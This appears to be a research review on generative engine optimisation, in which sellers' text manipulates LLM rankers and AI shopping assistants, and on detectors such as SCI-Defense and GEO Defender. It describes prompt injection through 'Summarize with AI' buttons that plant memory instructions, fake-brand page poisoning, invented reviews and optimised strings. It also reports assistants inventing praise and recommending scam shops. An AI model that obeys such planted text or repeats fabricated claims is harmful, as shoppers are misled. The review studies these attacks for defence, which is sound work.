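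On average, the truthful page did no better than the seller's original page, but this is weak evidence about honest optimisation in general. The truthful page was a control, written without any attempt to raise the product's rank, and it disclosed a flaw that should have ruled the product out. SafeGEO did not test honest, well-written pages for products that suit the request, and such pages might gain a lot or nothing.

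The very large gains also depend on the set-up. The writer of the misleading page knew which requirement the product failed, while a real seller has to guess what each shopper needs. On DeepSeek, the average rate for the realistic pages fell from 76% to 58% when the seller's page came last among the documents instead of first. It rose to 99% when the model received only five documents.

### Feedback, information and freedom to edit

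*Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by some of the same researchers, argues that testing methods with the same ranker and score does not make the comparison fair if one may only append a short string while another may rewrite the whole page. The second could win because it has more freedom, even if it is worse at searching for good text.

The paper proposes describing each change by the part of the source it alters, the operation it performs and the cue it is meant to strengthen. Moving a test result to the top of a page, for instance, would be described as reordering the page's structure to make the evidence more prominent. Methods would then compete with the same permitted edits, access to the ranker and computing budget, and a benchmark would report whether the system still served the user's request. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't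 show whether the relative strength of attacks and ordinary rewriting would change under these rules.

Neither GEO-Bench nor the Amazon tests meet this standard, because in both the most successful attacks also used the most information. On Amazon, texts written without the query or any feedback succeeded about 2% of the time, compared with 3% to 12% for those written with the query and 46% for CORE, which used both the query and feedback. In GEO-Bench, TAP outperformed Zero-Shot, and this comparison isolates the effect of feedback more cleanly because the same model wrote the same kind of text for both.

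Feedback cannot explain everything, because the misleading pages in SafeGEO were highly effective without it. Their writer also had the advantage of knowing the shopper's requirement. On the present evidence, a seller gains most from fluent text that gives the model a reason to choose the product for that particular request, especially if the seller can test the text on the ranker first. When the platform's prompt is unknown, optimised strings are the weakest attacks in GEO-Bench and do worse than the better white-hat rewrites. Purely stylistic rewriting has little effect in either GEO-Bench or the Amazon tests.

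These conclusions come from three experiments on small and medium-sized open models, GPT-4o-mini, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. None of the experiments included the leading commercial models of late 2026.

They also don't compare CORE or TAP with a truthful rewrite given the same query, number of attempts and access to the ranker, which is the comparison that would matter most to an honest seller. E-GEO came closest, but its optimiser searched for one prompt to suit every product, whereas CORE and TAP revised the text for each product separately.

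## Can a detector tell manipulation from honest writing?

Like honest sales copy, the most effective attacks are fluent and give reasons to buy, so a platform that wants to stop them has to distinguish between two similar kinds of text. Two defences from 2026 attempt this. SCI-Defense checks product listings for heavy persuasion, while GEO Defender trains a search system to prefer a page's original wording to an optimised version. Each stops most of the attacks in its own tests, but the two define an attack differently.

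### Filters for odd text

A perplexity filter misses almost all fluent attacks. When Yu and colleagues ran one on CORE's texts, it caught 2.8% of the arguments and 5.4% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.3% of honest texts.

The filter did worse on optimised web pages. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, set the threshold so that 99% of a sample of ordinary pages would pass. In the test, the filter flagged 15 of 616 optimised pages (2.4%) and 252 of 5,544 ordinary ones (4.5%), so a flagged page was less likely to be optimised than a page picked at random. This is probably because LLMs write very predictable prose, whereas ordinary web pages contain menus, part numbers and clumsy sentences.

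Yu and colleagues also tried filters that search for typical phrases. These caught 34% to 89% of CORE's texts, depending on the filter and the type of text. They also flagged 14% to 20% of honest texts, which often contain words such as "best" and "first".

### Five devices of persuasion

Yu and colleagues propose an alternative, SCI-Defense, in which an LLM judge scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices. They chose the devices from research on advertising, propaganda and deception.

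| Device | Ordinary use, low score | Manipulative use, high score |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | one certification, plainly stated | a pile of certifications and expert endorsements |
| Social proof | a star rating and number of reviews | claims that everyone is switching to the product |
| Scarcity and urgency | a delivery time | pressure to order before stock runs out |
| Comparative claims | a factual comparison of specifications | disparaging a named rival |
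| Narrative purposiveness | a description of features | step-by-step reasoning towards "choose this" |

A formula then combines the five scores:

total = the larger of (weighted sum of the five scores) and (boost)

boost = 0.5 + 0.6 × (highest score − 0.65), or zero if the highest score is below 0.65

SCI-Defense flags a listing whose total reaches 0.55. An invented review had moved the Gates engine hose from tenth place to first. Its listing scored 0.9 for narrative, 0.8 for comparisons and 0 for the other three devices. Narrative and comparisons each have a weight of 0.20, so the weighted sum is only 0.34. But the boost is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.65, so SCI-Defense flagged the hose and moved it back to tenth.

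The boost nearly always decides the outcome, so one device used forcefully is enough for a flag. This is useful because the platform can tell the seller which device caused the flag, and the seller can contest it.

Two smaller checks cover attacks that don't rely on persuasion. The first measures perplexity in blocks of ten tokens and uses the highest score, so that a long, normal description can't hide a short garbled string. The second compares the listing with its rivals to detect inflated relevance, looking for an unusual density of search terms, specifications and uses, and for superlatives that the product's rating contradicts. If any of the three checks flags a listing, the platform moves it below all the unflagged ones.

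The judge doesn't assess whether a claim is true. Yu and colleagues left that out on purpose, because honest listings are full of specifications and uses, and a judge without access to the query and the catalogue would flag many of them.

### How well it works on CORE

SCI-Defense detected 89.6% of CORE's arguments and 96.2% of its reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had moved a target into the top three. It did best on Amazon listings, where it caught 97.5% of arguments and every review. It caught only 50% of arguments and 77% of reviews on web passages, perhaps because an argument for an informative page sounds less like a sales pitch.

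These rates measure how well the judge recognises one attack that its designers knew in detail. Three of the four authors also worked on CORE, and they cite it as a source for two of the five devices, comparative claims and narrative purposiveness. Detection depends mostly on those two. Without the narrative device, it falls to 59% of arguments and 40% of reviews.

One author's link to TopCited.ai is also a commercial interest, and the paper gives no results from that company's use of SCI-Defense.

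A simple length check did nearly as well as the judge, catching 87% of arguments and 80% of reviews at a 1.1% false positive rate, because CORE's texts are so long. Yu and colleagues therefore compared attacks and honest texts of similar length. At the shortest and longest lengths where the two overlap, the judge scored a random attack higher than a random honest text about 94% of the time, while the length check did little better than chance, so the judge responds to something other than length. When they cut the attacks to the length of honest listings, only 197 still reached the top three, but SCI-Defense missed 172 of them.

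GPT-4o-mini both wrote the attacks and judged the texts, and a model may find its own style easier to recognise. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o changed only 1.1% of the verdicts in a sample of 720 texts, but GPT-4o comes from the same developer.

### Rewriting or shortening every listing

A platform can also weaken attacks without identifying them. It can have an LLM paraphrase every listing in neutral language before ranking, or cut every description to 500 characters. Yu and colleagues compared both methods with SCI-Defense.

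| Outcome | Paraphrasing | Shortening | SCI-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful CORE attacks blocked, of 105 | 98 | 104 | 104 |
| Successful manipulative rewrites blocked, of 51 | 35 | 30 | 10 |
| Successful stylistic rewrites pushed back out of the top three, of 44 | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Honest products pushed out of the top three, of 1,078 | 43 | 48 | 6 |

The second and third rows cover single rewrites using the methods from the first GEO study. Paraphrasing undid about 68% of both the manipulative and the stylistic rewrites, and shortening undid slightly under 60% of both. Neither paraphrasing nor shortening distinguishes between a seller who invents evidence and one who improves the prose. SCI-Defense let through all the stylistic rewrites, but also most of the manipulative ones.

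The last row understates the disruption to honest sellers. Yu and colleagues report that paraphrasing displaced 43 of 1,078 honest products, or 4.0%, but most of those 1,078 were never in the top three. The test's 120 searches had 360 top-three places. Paraphrasing displaced an honest product from at least 12% of them, shortening from 13% and SCI-Defense from about 2%. Another product moved up each time, so sellers' losses and gains partly cancel out. But paraphrasing doesn't flag products, so a seller who loses a place because of it has no decision to appeal.

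### A catalogue of a million listings

A false positive rate of 1.2% sounds low, but how often a flag is correct also depends on how many listings contain attacks. If p is the share that do, r the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then:

share of flags that are correct = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The table applies this to a million listings. It uses invented values of p and the average detection rate for CORE's two types of text, which is 92.9%.

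| Listings with an attack | Attacks flagged | Honest listings flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 929 | 11,988 | 7% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,290 | 11,880 | 44% |
| 100,000 (10%) | 92,900 | 10,800 | 90% |

Most flags are wrong unless at least 1.3% of the catalogue contains attacks of this type. In every case, the detector flags between 10,000 and 12,000 honest sellers. If the errors are spread evenly across searches with ten candidates, at least one honest product would drop to the bottom in about 11% of searches.

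The same sellers would be wrongly flagged each time, because the judge gives nearly identical scores when it rereads a text. Some would be flagged only because of how the platform had worded the judge's instructions. When Yu and colleagues reworded the instructions in a test on 180 car-related texts, only 72% of the texts got the same verdict in all five scorings. Manufacturers with many genuine certifications are also at particular risk, since removing the authority device would more than halve the false positive rate without letting through any more CORE attacks.

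Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a large catalogue would produce many false flags, and recommend human review. This is feasible for a large platform. In the 1% case, checking all 21,170 flags at an assumed five minutes each would take about 1,760 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. But if the platform demotes flagged products before reviewing them, honest sellers lose sales while they wait.

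### What the judge misses

The judge checks for persuasion, so text that raises a product's rank in other ways mostly passes. It caught all 240 short additions that contained invented certifications, endorsements, ratings or bestseller claims. SCI-Defense flagged 70% of the rewrites with invented quotations and 13% of those with invented references. But it flagged only 3% of those with added statistics and 2% of those with an overconfident tone, close to the 1.4% rate for honest Amazon listings. Listings written to inflate their relevance to the search also mostly passed.

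SCI-Defense also did poorly on optimised text, flagging 22% of 1,776 texts released with StealthRank, which optimises for both rank and readability. The judge flagged none, since the texts contain no persuasion that it detects. The perplexity check made nearly all the detections, but its threshold had been set on Amazon and web texts and was too high for this collection. With thresholds chosen in hindsight, perplexity alone could have caught 23% to 63% of the texts at a 1% false positive rate, depending on the model that produced them.

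Some of these misses may do a platform little harm. StealthRank's texts gained less than a third of a place in the GEO-Bench retest. Bajemon and Rochet (2026), in *Scoring Without the Engine*, found that adding quotations, statistics or references did not increase citations on any of ten recent engine families. But invented statistics raised products' ranks on ChatGPT in the LIVE-GEO experiment. Seller pages that simply left out a product's main flaw were among the most effective texts in SafeGEO, and an omission gives the judge nothing to score.

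Yu and colleagues conclude that a complete defence would also need to check claims against the query and the catalogue, much as LIVE-GEO checks numbers against specifications.

### GEO Defender

Li and colleagues developed GEO Defender to protect answers that cite web pages, rather than to protect ranked lists of products. They took 100 questions from the 2023 GEO-bench collection, found ten web pages for each, and rewrote one of them with seven GEO methods in turn. They trained GEO Defender on 12 questions and three of the methods, then tested it on the other 88 questions with all seven methods.

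The first part of the defence is a small reranker that selects five of the ten pages for the answering model. Li and colleagues trained it on pairs in which it should prefer the original page to the optimised version, or another relevant page to the optimised version. Training compares each page's probability of being ranked first before and after the change:

shift(page) = log(probability after training / probability before training)

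loss = −log σ(β × (shift of preferred page − shift of optimised page))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that Li and colleagues set to 0.1. As an invented example, suppose training cuts the optimised page's probability from 30% to 6% and raises an honest page's from 20% to 25%. The shifts are −1.61 and +0.22, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.61. Another term in the loss penalises the reranker for shifting the two honest pages by different amounts, which helps to keep their original order.

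The second part is a list of rules in the answering model's prompt. An LLM drafts the rules by comparing answers that avoided the optimised page with answers that cited it or wrongly dropped honest pages. Each rule lists warning signs, signs that a page is sound, and when the rule applies. The model can then treat a page as normal evidence, use it only as a fallback, or ignore it. Because the rules are plain text, they work with commercial models whose weights the platform cannot change.

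The table shows how often answers cited the optimised page, which Li and colleagues call the attack success rate. The last column gives citations to the other pages as a share of their total when no page was optimised.

| Model and defence | Answers citing the optimised page | Honest evidence still used |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five models, no defence | 50.32% | 87.80% |
| Average of five models, GEO Defender | 6.20% | 94.12% |
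| GPT-5.5, no defence | 45.45% | 89.66% |
| GPT-5.5, reranker only | 10.06% | 98.79% |
| GPT-5.5, written rules only | 10.39% | 77.99% |
| GPT-5.5, both | 5.03% | 86.68% |

The defence also worked on the four GEO methods that Li and colleagues left out of training, although results for two of them varied more. The GPT-5.5 results show that the rules work partly by making the model more reluctant to cite anything. The reranker alone blocks about as many optimised pages without this side effect. A general warning about suspicious sources, with no trained reranker or detailed rules, lowered the average success rate only to 46.98%.

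The 50.32% figure probably exaggerates the effect of the attacks. Li and colleagues counted every citation of the optimised page as a success, and they don't report how often answers cited the same page before optimisation. Without a defence, the optimised page was among the five selected pages in 345 of 616 cases, or 56%. If five of the ten pages were chosen at random, each page would be selected half the time, so many of the "successes" may be ordinary citations of a relevant page.

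If so, GEO Defender does much more than cancel the advantage from optimisation. Suppose answers cited the original page 40% of the time and optimisation raised this to 50%. Cancelling the advantage would return the page to 40%, but the defence reduces it to about 6%. That may be a fair penalty for a deceptive page, but it is severe for a publisher who only hired someone to improve the writing. The 94.12% figure doesn't include this loss of citations, because it counts only citations to the nine pages that nobody had rewritten for the test.

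### One rewrite, two labels

The two teams classify the same kinds of rewriting in opposite ways. Yu and colleagues treat purely stylistic rewriting as legitimate, so they count it as an error when SCI-Defense flags such a rewrite, which it did 1.7% of the time. Li and colleagues include the method from the first GEO study among their seven attack methods, and they count it as an error when an answer cites the rewritten page. Another of the seven is AutoGEO, which its developers describe as cooperative.

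Li and colleagues distinguish manipulation from optimisation by intent rather than technique. They define an attack as the malicious use of a GEO method to get a page selected and influence the answer. They say the resulting pages stay true to the originals and need not contain false statements or hidden commands. This may not be true of every page, because the prompts in the first GEO study allowed invented statistics and sources, and Li and colleagues don't report checking the facts.

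The reranker's training data contains no information about intent. The researchers counted a page as an attack if they had rewritten it with a GEO tool, but a charity could have produced the same page with the same tool. The reranker can therefore learn to recognise optimised text, but not malicious intent. As more honest publishers use these tools, it would demote more of them.

SCI-Defense partly avoids the question of intent by looking for specific devices, but choosing those devices still requires a judgement about what counts as manipulation. Nimase and colleagues used a judge that looks for any attempt to influence a ranking system, and it flagged about three-quarters of rewrites with added statistics. SCI-Defense flagged 3% of rewrites made with a prompt from the same source. The products differed, and the broader judge also flagged more unaltered descriptions, but a gap this large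 suggests that the verdict depends heavily on what the platform tells the judge to look for.

### What a text can reveal about purpose

A detector that uses only the text must give identical texts the same score. If two companies both publish the honest rewrite of the Marlow Mini listing, one to help customers compare sizes and the other only to rise in AI rankings, such a detector cannot tell them apart. Shoppers have no reason to care about the difference, because the listing is equally true and useful in both cases.

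Some texts reveal their purpose because they have no use for a human reader, such as an instruction to AI models in white letters on a white background or a garbled string that an algorithm has optimised. Intent to persuade doesn't distinguish manipulation from ordinary advertising, since nearly all advertising is written to persuade. If a rewrite is factually accurate, a detector can at most find signs that the text was optimised.

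Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) attempt this narrower task in *GEO-Flag*, trying to predict whether someone has optimised a page for generative engines, whatever the reason. Their benchmark contains 3,200 texts on health, finance, technology and travel. The honest examples include web pages from before October 2022, copies that an LLM had polished but not optimised for visibility, and new articles that an LLM had written from summaries.

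Existing detectors often failed to distinguish optimisation from AI writing. The false positive rates below follow from the accuracy figures that Chu and colleagues report. The human-written group includes the polished copies.

| Detector | Honest human-written pages flagged | Honest AI-written pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model | 6.7% | 62.5% |
| Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector | 4.2% | 80.8% |
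| Detector trained on pairs of pages | 0.8% | 11.7% |

The last row shows Chu and colleagues' own detector. During training, an optimised page had to score higher than its original by a set margin, while a page polished by an LLM had to score about the same as its original. This taught the detector to ignore ordinary LLM editing, but it still wrongly flagged more than a tenth of honest AI-written pages. Many small sellers now use an LLM to write their listings, and even this detector would flag honest ones far more often than listings written by people.

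The same errors make it hard to estimate how common optimisation is. The detector flagged 8.9% of 10,095 pages from Google and Gemini search results. If half of the honest pages were AI-written and the error rates from the benchmark applied, it would flag about 6% of honest pages, so false positives could account for most of the flagged pages. The 8.9% also can't be used as the share of attacks in the catalogue calculation, because it includes harmless optimisation.

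A platform has information that a text-only detector lacks. It can compare a listing with its earlier versions, check a review against purchase records and check a figure against the manufacturer's specifications. Earlier versions would show that a description changed just before the product's rank rose, but not why the seller changed it. Purchase records and specifications are more useful because they test whether the text is genuine, and a platform can require genuine text without knowing the writer's motive.

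Another option is to limit how much any one technique can gain. Bajemon and Rochet, whose company has used such a score in production, rate pages from 0 to 100 on eleven features of the text, such as the density of statistics. Before adding the features up, they apply a square root to each one:

adjusted feature = 100 × √(feature / 100)

A feature that rises from 0 to 10 contributes 31.6 to the score before weighting, while one that rises from 0 to 80 contributes 89.4, only 2.8 times as much for an increase eight times as large. In a test on 500 pages, adding more of the features that the score rewards gained an attacker at most 6 points. But ordinary web-spam filters detected manipulation better than the score did, and the score missed unfamiliar attacks completely. Because its formulas only measure patterns in the text, an invented statistic can earn as many points as a real one.

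## What has been found on the live web

Researchers wrote nearly all the manipulated texts described so far. There is less evidence of companies using such methods, and that evidence concerns plain-language instructions and mass-produced promotional articles, not optimised strings.

### Instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons

The clearest record of commercial use comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found that 31 companies, in fields such as finance, health and law, had used 50 different prompts to try to make assistants favour them in future conversations. All 31 were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products.

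The companies hid most of these prompts behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the reader's assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains a request to summarise the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, so an assistant that complies may still favour the company weeks later. The most aggressive prompts included instructions to store whole passages of sales copy.

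Because the instruction arrives as the user's own message, training a model to ignore commands in retrieved pages would not stop it.

Microsoft traced the practice to free software tools, including website plugins. Its count shows only that companies attempt this. Microsoft doesn't report how often assistants stored the instruction or whether any recommendation changed, and it notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft sells software that can search for such links, so it benefits if customers worry about them.

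### The watch that did not exist

In March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed how easily a seller can buy fabricated publicity. According to China Media Project (2026), an industry insider working with CCTV promoted an invented smartwatch, the Apollo-9, using the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program sold openly on a Chinese shopping site. The program automatically published large numbers of expert reviews, industry rankings and customer comments, according to TechRepublic's *China Probe*. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the watch, and three days later several platforms were recommending it.

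Although the watch was a demonstration, the program was a commercial product. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the same investigation found companies publishing promotional articles in bulk to influence AI answers. How often this works is unknown.

The research firm iiMedia estimates that China's GEO market grew by 67% in 2025, to 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*. The figure covers the whole industry, so it doesn't show how much companies spend on fabrication.

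### FORGE: fake brands in real search results

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, measured how often models repeat such fabrications once a search has found them. Their benchmark, FORGE, covers 225 products and services in 15 categories, from phones to restaurants. To avoid misleading shoppers, they saved ten real search results for each request, mostly in Chinese, and altered only the saved copies. In the main test, they replaced the most prominent real brand in each of the top three pages with an invented one and left the rest of the text unchanged. The altered pages contained no instructions to the model and no optimised wording.

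A model counted as fooled if its answer named the invented brand. All 12 models were fooled at least some of the time, in 43% of answers on average. The rate was 13% for Gemini 3 Flash, 40% for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 74% for the most vulnerable open model. In 275 trials with unaltered pages, no answer named an invented brand.

The models named the fake in 82% of answers about restaurants and 60% of those about dietary supplements, but in only 23% of those about phones and computers. Luo and Chen also had six open models name brands without search results, and fakes did worse in categories where these models tended to name the same real brands (a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories). A likely reason is that a model's training data covers the main phone makers but few restaurants in Shenzhen, so the model can more easily compare an unfamiliar phone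 brand with real ones.

In a test on the six open models, a single altered page in first place put the fake brand into 2% to 27% of answers, depending on the model. In any lower position, it did so in only 1% to 4%. The test covered only phones, home appliances and electronics, the three most resistant categories, so a single page might have a larger effect in other categories.

An outsider also has a good chance of planting text in the first-place result. Forums, blogs and other sites that let anyone post held at least 52% of the first places in the saved results. A fake review on one of these sites benefits from the site's existing good ranking, but the review's own page still has to reach the top. FORGE skipped that step by altering pages that were already at the top.

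Swapping the name also gave the fake brand all the praise the page had for the real one. When Luo and Chen instead inserted a promotional paragraph and left the real brands in place, the effect was weaker on average. Replacing the whole text with an invented review, which is closer to what the Chinese program did, worked better than the swap on 11 of the 12 models.

When Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended a fake screen protector, they added praise that the altered pages did not contain, including a claim that technical forums often recommend it.

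### What reduced the rate

Luo and Chen tested four defences. They tested the second and fourth only on the six open models, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Defence | Effect on fake recommendations | Honest recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the model about unfamiliar brands | 10.5 points more | not reported |
| Keep only brands the model also names without search results | 95% removed | 62% to 79% |
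| Keep only brands that appear in at least four of the ten pages | 90% removed | 52% to 73% |
| Move pages that anyone can write to the end | from 50.4% to 42.1% of answers | none |

The warning backfired most on commercial models, where the rate of fooled answers rose by 24 points on average. Part of that rise may come from how the test counts failures. It counts an answer as fooled even if the answer names the fake brand only to warn against it, and a model told to be sceptical may give more such warnings. Luo and Chen found hardly any warnings among the 1,154 fooled answers in the main test, but the models in that test had not been told to be sceptical.

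The second and third defences look effective partly because of how the experiment was set up. The altered brand appeared in three pages and the third defence required four, so a seller could get past it by planting one more page. The second defence removes almost any brand the model doesn't know, including honest new brands from small manufacturers such as the maker of the Marlow Mini.

Turning off a model's step-by-step reasoning also lowered the rate, by 18 points on Qwen3.5-9B and 9 points on GLM-4.6V-Flash. Luo and Chen suggest that a model's reasoning about altered pages can lead it to accept their claims.

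### Old search tricks against new engines

FORGE assumes that the search has already returned the altered pages. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI search engines return sites that use established black-hat tricks. They collected 1,000 real sites that had reached Google's top 50 results through methods such as link farms, keyword stuffing and cloaking (showing search engines a different page from the one visitors see). They then put the same queries to nine AI search engines, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity.

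On average, the engines went on to search for 84.3% of the queries, 1.8% of the sites then appeared among the retrieved pages, and the answer kept 14.8% of those. Multiplying the three gives the share of sites that reached an answer:

0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148 = 0.0022, or 0.22%

The paper reports that the engines blocked 99.78% of the attacks, but this count is generous because it includes every site that an engine didn't retrieve. An honest site ranked fortieth on Google would often miss an AI engine's much shorter list too. ChatGPT didn't search for 76% of the queries, many of which used terms for illegal goods or content. The result is weak evidence about ordinary shopping questions.

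Chen and colleagues also designed seven techniques for AI engines and tested them on 450 websites of their own. Two of the techniques, rewritten-query stuffing and segmented text, doubled the rate of successful manipulation compared with the baseline. Li and colleagues cite the study as evidence that manipulation aimed at the answering model still works when older techniques fail. But rewritten-query stuffing fills a page with the searches the engine is likely to write, so it works at least partly by getting the page retrieved. The experiment shows that the engines are vulnerable, but it does not show that sellers already use these techniques.

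### How common are optimised pages?

GEO-Flag roughly estimates how widespread optimisation is, whether honest or not. Chu and colleagues collected the pages that Google listed and the pages that Gemini cited for 1,000 real search queries. Their detector flagged 9.1% of Gemini's pages and 8.1% of Google's. With every query weighted equally, the gap was 1.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4).

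Recently modified pages were more likely to be flagged. The share rose from 7.0% of pages last modified in 2024 to 12.8% for 2025 and 16.4% for 2026, although only a fifth of all pages gave a usable date. Part of the rise may reflect the spread of AI writing, since the detector wrongly flagged 11.7% of honest AI-written pages in the benchmark. That error alone would not account for the 2026 figure. The benchmark results imply that the detector catches about 92% of optimised pages. Even if every honest page from 2026 was AI-written, about 6% of the pages would have to be optimised to produce the observed rate:

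(16.4 − 11.7) / (92 − 11.7) = 0.06

This assumes that the detector makes errors at the same rate on live pages as in the benchmark, which nobody has checked.

The detector flagged 11 of 54 Amazon pages (20%) and none of 613 Wikipedia pages. With so few Amazon pages, the underlying rate could be from about 12% to 33%. The benchmark consisted of informational texts, not product listings, and the detector may wrongly flag an ordinary list of features as optimisation.

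Chu and colleagues checked 6,663 citations on the flagged pages and found that 69% led to sources with little editorial accountability or to pages that readers could not easily inspect. They didn't check the citations on unflagged pages, so the 69% figure doesn't show that optimised pages cite worse sources than others.

### Risky shops in ordinary answers

A fraudulent shop can also appear in an assistant's answer without adversarial text. In September 2026, the brand-protection company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, and collected 6,795 answers. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The assistants recommended the risky site in 57% of the answers that included one, listed it without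 comment in 34% and warned against it in 9%.

Podqi's figures include active scams, suspected sellers of counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses that a scammer could later take over, as Antipov (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. Risky sites appeared in about 9% of all answers, so roughly 5% of answers recommended one. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month. Podqi sells protection against counterfeiters and wrote the questions itself, so the rates may not match what ordinary shoppers see.

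Answers to questions about international delivery and regional websites were the most likely to include risky sites, at 16%. Some assistants made up regional shops for brands that had none. In one answer, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

An earlier case shows that a scam can succeed without an adversarial string. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found copies of two British retailers' websites in ChatGPT's shopping results. One retailer, the shoe and bag seller Russell & Bromley, had gone into administration in January 2026 and no longer had its own website. Shoppers still searched for the name. The scammers had registered addresses containing it and copied the look of the original site. Such a copy matches the request closely and has no official shop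 to compete with. An Ask Silver representative suggested that someone may have "poisoned" ChatGPT's language model, but the missing website is a simpler explanation.

### What nobody has reported finding

These investigations were not designed to find gradient-optimised strings, and none reports one on a real shop. Microsoft looked for instructions inside links, Podqi classified shops by the risk they posed, and GEO-Flag was trained on readable pages. A large marketplace could check for such strings by running a perplexity filter over its catalogue and having people read the highest-scoring listings.

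Such strings are probably rare, because they are fragile and a seller can produce fake reviews or plain-English instructions more easily.

Microsoft's findings concern links that open an assistant, so they don't show how often sellers hide instructions in product descriptions. The commercial effect is also unmeasured. Microsoft doesn't say whether the prompts brought any company new customers, and Podqi's test doesn't show how many people bought from the risky shops.

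## Where the line between optimisation and manipulation is drawn

Wanting to be recommended doesn't distinguish manipulation from optimisation. The companies that Microsoft found hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons wanted more customers, and so does a seller who honestly rewrites a product page. Researchers have proposed several other criteria, but some texts count as manipulation under one and optimisation under another.

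To compare them, suppose the maker of the Marlow Mini, the $79 drip coffee machine, is considering seven changes to its listing:

- clearer wording, as in the honest rewrite shown earlier
- a verified rating of 4.6 out of 5 from 212 buyers, which the shop's purchase records confirm
- an invented statistic, that the machine brews 30% faster than others of its size
- an invented review by a customer who doesn't exist
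- an optimised string of word fragments and punctuation, which means nothing to a reader but raises the machine's rank
- a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, telling AI assistants to recommend only this machine
- a true sentence for the ranker, saying that the machine suits small kitchens, small flats and small offices

The last sentence gives shoppers almost no new information, because the listing already includes the width. The maker would add that sentence only to raise the product's ranking. Suppose also that the maker believes the Marlow Mini is the best machine of its size, and that a person writes everything except the optimised string.

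### How the text was produced

Microsoft's guidelines for sites listed in its search engine, Bing, used to classify text as malicious if a computer had generated it without human involvement, and sites that published such text risked penalties. Search Engine Journal reports that Microsoft dropped this rule when it rewrote the guidelines in February 2026. Microsoft now warns that Bing may exclude large-scale content that nobody has checked or edited.

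Some researchers also classify by method, as Nimase and colleagues do with the white-hat label in the 2026 GEO-Bench.

A rule against machine-optimised text would prohibit the string in the Marlow Mini's listing. But it would allow the hidden instruction and the invented review, because a person wrote both, and it would prohibit the clearer wording if the maker had used a program to improve it. E-GEO's revised prompts showed that automatic optimisation doesn't have to make text less honest.

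### What the seller intended

Li and colleagues, who developed GEO Defender, distinguish optimisation from manipulation by intent. They credit this view to Martinez, but Martinez distinguishes the two by the constraints a writer accepts, such as keeping the facts true.

Everyone who uses a generative engine optimisation (GEO) method wants to influence the answer, so the definition of an attack depends entirely on the word "malicious", which is not explained further.

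Intent is easiest to judge when the seller lies. The maker of the Marlow Mini knows that nobody measured the brewing time, so the invented statistic is a deliberate deception. The intent behind the hidden instruction is harder to judge, because the maker might see it as correcting a ranking that unfairly favours big brands. Some of the companies in Microsoft's investigation may also have been sincere. One health service used a prompt asking assistants to remember it as a "source of expertise", and it may well have believed that description was accurate.

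Microsoft compares the buttons to adware, software that keeps showing advertisements a user never agreed to. In both cases, the promotion persists and reaches the user without their clear awareness or informed consent. This objection doesn't depend on the motives of the company using the buttons. To check for consent, a platform only needs to compare what users are told the button does with what it actually does.

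### What happens to the shopper

Another approach is to ask whether the shopper ends up worse off. Wu and colleagues' answer-quality scores and SafeGEO's checks of the shopper's requirements both measure this. They show how much damage a technique does, but are a poor rule for judging an individual text.

Suppose the Marlow Mini is the best choice for 70 of every 100 shoppers, but an assistant recommends it to only 20 of those 70 and to nobody else. The hidden instruction makes the assistant recommend it to all 100. Fifty shoppers then get a better recommendation, and at most 30 get a worse one. A platform that judged the instruction only by its overall effect would have to allow it.

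The assistant is no longer comparing machines, so it would still recommend the Marlow Mini if a rival released a better one next month. The recommendation could then do shoppers more harm than good, even though the listing hadn't changed. The maker can't know in advance whether shoppers will benefit overall, because that depends on who asks and what else is for sale.

### Martinez's four tests

Martinez argues that an attack and an honest rewrite can pursue the same goal, and that the difference lies in what the writer is willing to do to reach it. A text has to pass four tests:

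| Test | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Preserved meaning | Do the facts and qualifications remain true? |
| Authentic evidence | Can others verify the statistics, reviews and references? |
| Separation of content and instructions | Does the text inform the user, without hidden commands to the model? |
| Disclosure and fairness | Is the commercial intent open, and does the text avoid inventing faults in rivals? |

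Under these tests, reorganising paragraphs or adding a verified source is generally acceptable, but inventing a testimonial is not, even if it reads smoothly. The review CORE generated for the Gates engine hose fails because both the customer and the rival's defect are made up.

The third test covers the optimised string only if it is read broadly. The string fails the test because it doesn't inform the user, even though it changes no facts about the coffee machine, cites no evidence and contains no command that a person could recognise. Martinez lists text directed at the model as a violation, but a platform that shortened the test to "no hidden commands" would allow the string.

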